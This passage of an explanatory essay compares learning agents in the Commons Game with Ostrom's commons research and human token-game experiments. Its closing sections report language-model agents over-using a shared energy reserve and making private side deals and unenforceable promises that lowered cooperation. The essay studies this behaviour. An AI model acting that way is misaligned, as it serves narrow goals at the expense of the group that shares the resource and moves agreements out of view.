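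This is a general feature of empirical game-theoretic analysis, in which researchers estimate payoffs by simulation and then analyze the resulting smaller game. According to *Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2024), a survey of the field, such an analysis can be useful if the included strategies represent real behavior, and adding more strategies can bring it closer to the full game. An equilibrium of the smaller game may not be an equilibrium of the full game. *Evaluating Strategy Exploration in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2021) gives an example in which the smaller game's equilibrium is the least stable of that game's outcomes once players can use any strategy in the full game.

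Universal tagging is therefore an equilibrium when agents can choose only between the two kinds of policy that training produced, but a third kind might do better against eleven taggers. For example, an agent that remembered which neighbors had left it alone could tag only the others. The agents in the 2017 model could not learn this because they had no memory and could not tell one another apart.

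Researchers still use Schelling diagrams, now also for language models. *OpenSocialJax* (2026) tested five agents running on GPT-6-Luna in social dilemma games, with prompts that made each agent either cooperate or defect. In a game where apples grow only if someone cleans, an agent earned more by cooperating than by defecting when the other four defected, so defection was not dominant. Defecting still earned more when the other four cooperated.

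## Do the agents behave like the people in Ostrom's commons research?

### Rules that users make themselves

Ostrom found that people who share a resource often govern it by rules they make themselves, without state control or private ownership. She and her colleagues compared case studies from around the world. Of 44 groups of inshore fishers, 33 had informal rules about who could fish in a place and how much they had to limit their fishing, and no government managed any of them. Of 25 farmer-run irrigation systems, 18 performed well.

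The rules varied so much from place to place that Ostrom could not link any particular rule to success. She looked instead for broader features that long-lasting systems shared and failed ones lacked. In *Governing the Commons*, she described eight "design principles," four of which are relevant to the Commons Game.

| Design principle | In lasting systems | In the Commons Game |
|---|---|---|
| Boundaries | Users know who may harvest and where the resource ends | None, unless an agent defends an area |
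| Monitoring | Users, or people accountable to them, watch the harvest and the resource | Agents see others nearby but cannot tell them apart |
| Graduated sanctions | Penalties start low and rise for repeat offenders | Every tag lasts 25 steps |
| A say in the rules | Most people affected can help to change the rules | No rules, and no way to discuss any |

The agents could not have developed graduated sanctions even if these had increased their rewards, because an agent without memory cannot recognize a repeat offender. The model therefore leaves out most of what Ostrom thought made self-government work. But the collapse of the resource in the model doesn't contradict her findings. Ostrom, Roy Gardner and James Walker concluded that people overharvest much as standard theory predicts when they don't know one another, cannot communicate effectively and so cannot form agreements. The twelve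 agents are in the same position, so the most useful comparison is with laboratory experiments that start people there and then add plots, communication or punishment.

### Token games with people

In these experiments, five people at computers move figures around a shared grid and collect tokens worth a cent or two each. The tokens regrow by much the same rule as the apples in the model.

In *Effect of rule choice in dynamic interactive spatial commons* (2008), Janssen, Goldstone and colleagues, including Ostrom, tested whether people would pay for private plots. In the first round, 165 students in 33 groups could harvest anywhere. Every group emptied the screen, in 82 seconds on average, and then had nothing to harvest for about three more minutes. Each person collected about 180 tokens, and the researchers estimated that steady harvesting would have brought about 540.

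Before the second round, 20 of the groups could vote to divide the screen into five equal plots. A vote in favor cost 50 tokens, and the plots came into force if at least three of the five members paid. Nine groups chose plots. Their members collected 278 tokens each in the second round, against 178 in the eleven groups that kept open access, and their tokens lasted 290 seconds instead of 86. If the groups that chose plots were more cooperative to begin with, that probably explains little of the difference, because members of nine other groups collected 289 tokens each when the researchers imposed plots on them.

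The plots worked even though people could steal. Each time someone took a token from another plot, the computer had a 10 percent chance of catching them. The sanction was graduated, with a fine of 5 tokens the first time, 10 the second and 15 after that. The expected gain from stealing a token was therefore 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 tokens at first, zero after one fine, and a loss of 0.5 after two. People stole about 16 tokens each, mostly along the borders of their own plots.

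Janssen and Ostrom (2008) ran a similar game in *TURFS in the lab*. They kept the resource open in all three rounds but let people talk face to face. Without communication, people depleted the tokens quickly every time. When they could talk, they agreed to divide up the space and harvest more slowly. Those who had already taken part in an experiment with private plots tended to copy that arrangement. Newcomers needed an extra round to manage the resource equally well, but they invented a wider range of rules.

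In *Lab Experiments for the Study of Social-Ecological Systems* (2010), Janssen, Holahan and colleagues separated the effects of communication and punishment. Ostrom was again one of the researchers, and the 165 participants again played in groups of five. Each group played six four-minute periods. In three consecutive periods, members could chat by text beforehand, fine one another during play, or both, depending on the group. In the other three they could do neither. A fine took two tokens from the target and cost the sender one. A group that harvested as well as possible could expect about 665 tokens per period.

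The average harvests per group and period in the table come from Reason's *The Talking Cure for the Tragedy of the Commons*.

| First three periods | Tokens | Last three periods | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 292 | Talk and fines | 451 |
| Neither | 265 | Fines only | 247 |
| Fines only | 280 | Neither | 256 |
| Talk and fines | 402 | Neither | 331 |
| Talk only | 441 | Neither | 415 |

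Groups harvested more when they could chat, and those that had only chatted kept most of the gain after they lost the chat. Groups that had also been able to fine one another lost more of the gain. Janssen, Holahan and colleagues found that this larger loss occurred in groups that had actually used fines, and they suspect that fining weakened the agreements people had made.

Fines alone did not help, but the evidence that they did harm is weaker. The average harvest fell significantly, from 265 to 247 tokens, when groups that had started with neither option gained the power to fine. However, in a statistical model of all 33 groups, fines had no significant effect on the harvest in the same period, though they were followed by a lower harvest later on. Part of the drop may also be the tokens the fines destroyed. These groups used about three fines per period, and each destroyed three tokens,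 which accounts for about 9 of the 18 missing tokens if the averages are net of fines, as in the published chart.

### Why did punishment alone help only the agents?

According to Janssen, Holahan and colleagues, a fine without an explanation is hard to interpret because the person fined can't tell whether they harvested too much, too fast or in the wrong place. Fined people slowed down when participants could talk to each other, but without communication they harvested no differently from anyone else.

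A tag takes its target out of the game for a while, which reduces pressure on the stock even if the target learns nothing, and the tagger can benefit immediately. A fined person can keep harvesting, so a fine helps the stock only if that person decides to take less. The person who sends the fine pays a token and gains nothing unless the target slows down. People who couldn't talk to each other also held back from fining because they feared retaliation.

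This difference could explain why punishment alone helped the agents and not the people, but only if people punished often enough. A tag lasts 2.5 percent of an episode, which is equivalent to 6 seconds of a four-minute period. Five people who empty the screen in 90 seconds spend 450 person-seconds harvesting. If each of the three fines per period had been a 6-second time-out, together they would have removed only 18 person-seconds, or 4 percent. To preserve the tokens, people would have to use time-outs much more often than they used fines. They might well do so, since a time-out can benefit the person who imposes it.

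This explanation fits the failure of ordinary agents in Hughes and colleagues' version of Harvest, which used fines. But nobody has tested it by changing only the penalty. The NIPS reviewer who doubted the beam's realism asked for a comparison of how agents learn under the two penalties, which Perolat and colleagues did not include. The equivalent experiment with people would be a token game with time-outs and no chat.

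### Territory and inequality

The agents won territory by force, while people in the token games got it through talk, a vote or the researchers' decision. Perolat and colleagues write that territories "emerged spontaneously" in Janssen and Ostrom's experiment. Nobody imposed them, but people agreed on them face to face, which the agents could not do. Hertz, Koster and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Matrix*, note that people who can talk but not punish divide the space into regions of equal size, whereas the agents' territories increased inequality.

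Outside the laboratory, people do use force, as in Maine, where groups of lobster fishers known as harbor gangs keep outsiders away by cutting their trap lines. Reason credits this informal system with a more sustainable fishery and higher incomes. Cutting a line stops an intruder from fishing with that trap, so it is more like a tag than a fine. This gives some support to the claim that the beam is realistic, but the gangs defend territory as groups, while each agent in the Commons Game defends it alone.

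On the walled maps, inequality emerged where agents could easily keep others out, but among people it rose when they lost their private plots. Janssen, Goldstone and colleagues restored open access in the third round, and the groups that had chosen plots collected 1,002 tokens, up from 892 in the first round. But people who had voted for plots kept harvesting slowly, and those who had voted against them took advantage. Across all groups that had had plots, chosen or imposed, the variance in members' shares rose from 0.036 in the first round to 0.057 in the third.

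Another result from the same experiment looks more like the agents' recovery. In the first round, groups whose members harvested very unequal amounts collected more in total, although they weren't coordinating. Some people moved slowly, so the stock lasted longer and regrew more, and faster players collected the extra tokens. The slow players reduced harvesting pressure much as tagged agents did, but without any conflict.

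### Trial and error or negotiation?

Researchers usually explain successful self-government as the result of negotiation. Perolat and colleagues' agents cannot bargain, build consensus, think about one another's thoughts or appeal to local officials, yet they sometimes avoid exhausting the resource. Other species also solve commons problems. Perolat and colleagues therefore suggest that trial and error alone may sometimes be enough. They call their approach "reductionist" and acknowledge that it leaves out the ways people organize.

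The NIPS reviewer who questioned the beam also questioned whether anyone could learn anything about human cognition from a model without bargaining. The submitted version had suggested that simple adaptation and the structure of the resource might matter more than researchers had "previously appreciated". The reviewer would have been surprised if behavioral economists had ignored either factor, and wanted citations. The published paper drops that sentence and keeps the more cautious suggestion.

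The cautious version is reasonable as a claim about what is possible, but the token games don't support it. In the 2008 experiment on plots, groups that never had plots exhausted their tokens as quickly in the third round as in the first. In 2010, groups that could neither talk nor fine emptied the screen even faster in their second and third periods than in their first. But three rounds is very little practice. The agents began to recover only after about 1,500 episodes, and people would need 100 hours to play that many rounds at four minutes each. People might eventually learn restraint, or learn to fight, but these experiments were far too short to show it.

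The orchard resets after every episode, so the agents could ruin it hundreds of times and keep learning. A real fishing community that destroys its stock may have to wait decades for another chance, or may never get one.

The agents also found a worse solution than people who could talk. They preserved the apples through constant conflict and tagged each other more than was good for the group. In the 2010 experiment, groups that could talk but could not fine each other had the highest opening harvests of any treatment.

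People can also combine trial and error with negotiation. Hertz and colleagues, drawing on Ostrom, describe whole groups developing norms and institutions through a kind of trial and error. The newcomers in the face-to-face experiment may have learned this way, by agreeing on a rule, seeing how it worked and then agreeing on a better one. The agents in the 2017 model could try out only their own actions, not shared rules.

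*Beyond the Matrix* brings the two lines of research together. Its authors include Marco Janssen, who led the token experiments, and Joel Leibo, who helped create the Commons Game. They argue that games with a single choice between cooperating and defecting leave out too much. Studies of long-lasting fisheries, for example, show that rules mostly govern where, when and how people harvest, rather than how much. Such rules can develop only in a game with space and time.

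Hertz and colleagues therefore want people and learning agents to play the same games. Researchers could change the layout of the resource, or an agent's memory or field of view, and see which kinds of cooperation develop. They could then test whether the agents' behavior predicts what people do, and use the human results to improve the agents.

This is a good argument for the method, but it doesn't show that the 2017 agents behave like people. Perolat and colleagues compared their results with the human experiments only in words, and another NIPS reviewer said that a quantitative comparison would have made the contribution to social science clearer.

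### Communication among language-model agents

Chacon-Chamorro, Pinzón and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems*, put people and artificial agents in the same game. The agents ran on GPT-4, a 2023 language model, and did not learn by reinforcement. The game, a version of Harvest, had six apple trees, and each disappeared permanently once someone took its last apple. A bot harvested without restraint throughout, and the researchers also removed apples at random up to three times per episode. Some groups could communicate, the people by short voice messages and the agents by text.

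People preserved the apples and trees better than the agents did. Communication helped the agents considerably, but they still did worse than people and tended to exhaust the apples within 250 steps. Only people played a longer test of 1,000 steps with slower regrowth, in which about 60 percent of the trees survived.

In this experiment, people did nearly as well without communication as with it, unlike in the token games. This may be because they could attack one another, because they played nine scenarios in a row, or because the separate trees made it obvious which apple to leave. The experiment doesn't show which of these mattered. Still, it is closer to the Commons Game than the token games are, and it suggests that people can sometimes sustain a commons without talking.

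Both people and agents used their messages mostly to share information about the game. They rarely proposed a group strategy or tried to make an agreement, so talk seems to have helped the agents mainly in ways other than negotiation.

Newer models can still overuse a resource when they can't communicate. In *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026), Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues had four copies of the same model share an energy reserve that could regrow, testing GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3 in turn. They told each agent to protect its own electricity supply. All three models preserved the reserve when regrowth could cover the agents' needs. When those needs were 10 or 20 percent above the highest possible regrowth, the agents overused it, even though they could have sustained it by cutting some of their demand. The researchers did not test whether communication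 would have prevented this.

The effect of communication may depend on who can read the messages. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) tested language-model agents in a game about contributing to a group, rather than harvesting from a commons. Average cooperation was 59 percent without communication, 70 percent with private messages alone, and 92 percent when agents could send public messages, with or without private ones. Gemini agents cooperated less with private messages alone (31.5 percent) than without communication (55.5 percent). The researchers argue that private messages led to side deals and promises that nobody could enforce, while public messages created norms that the agents followed.
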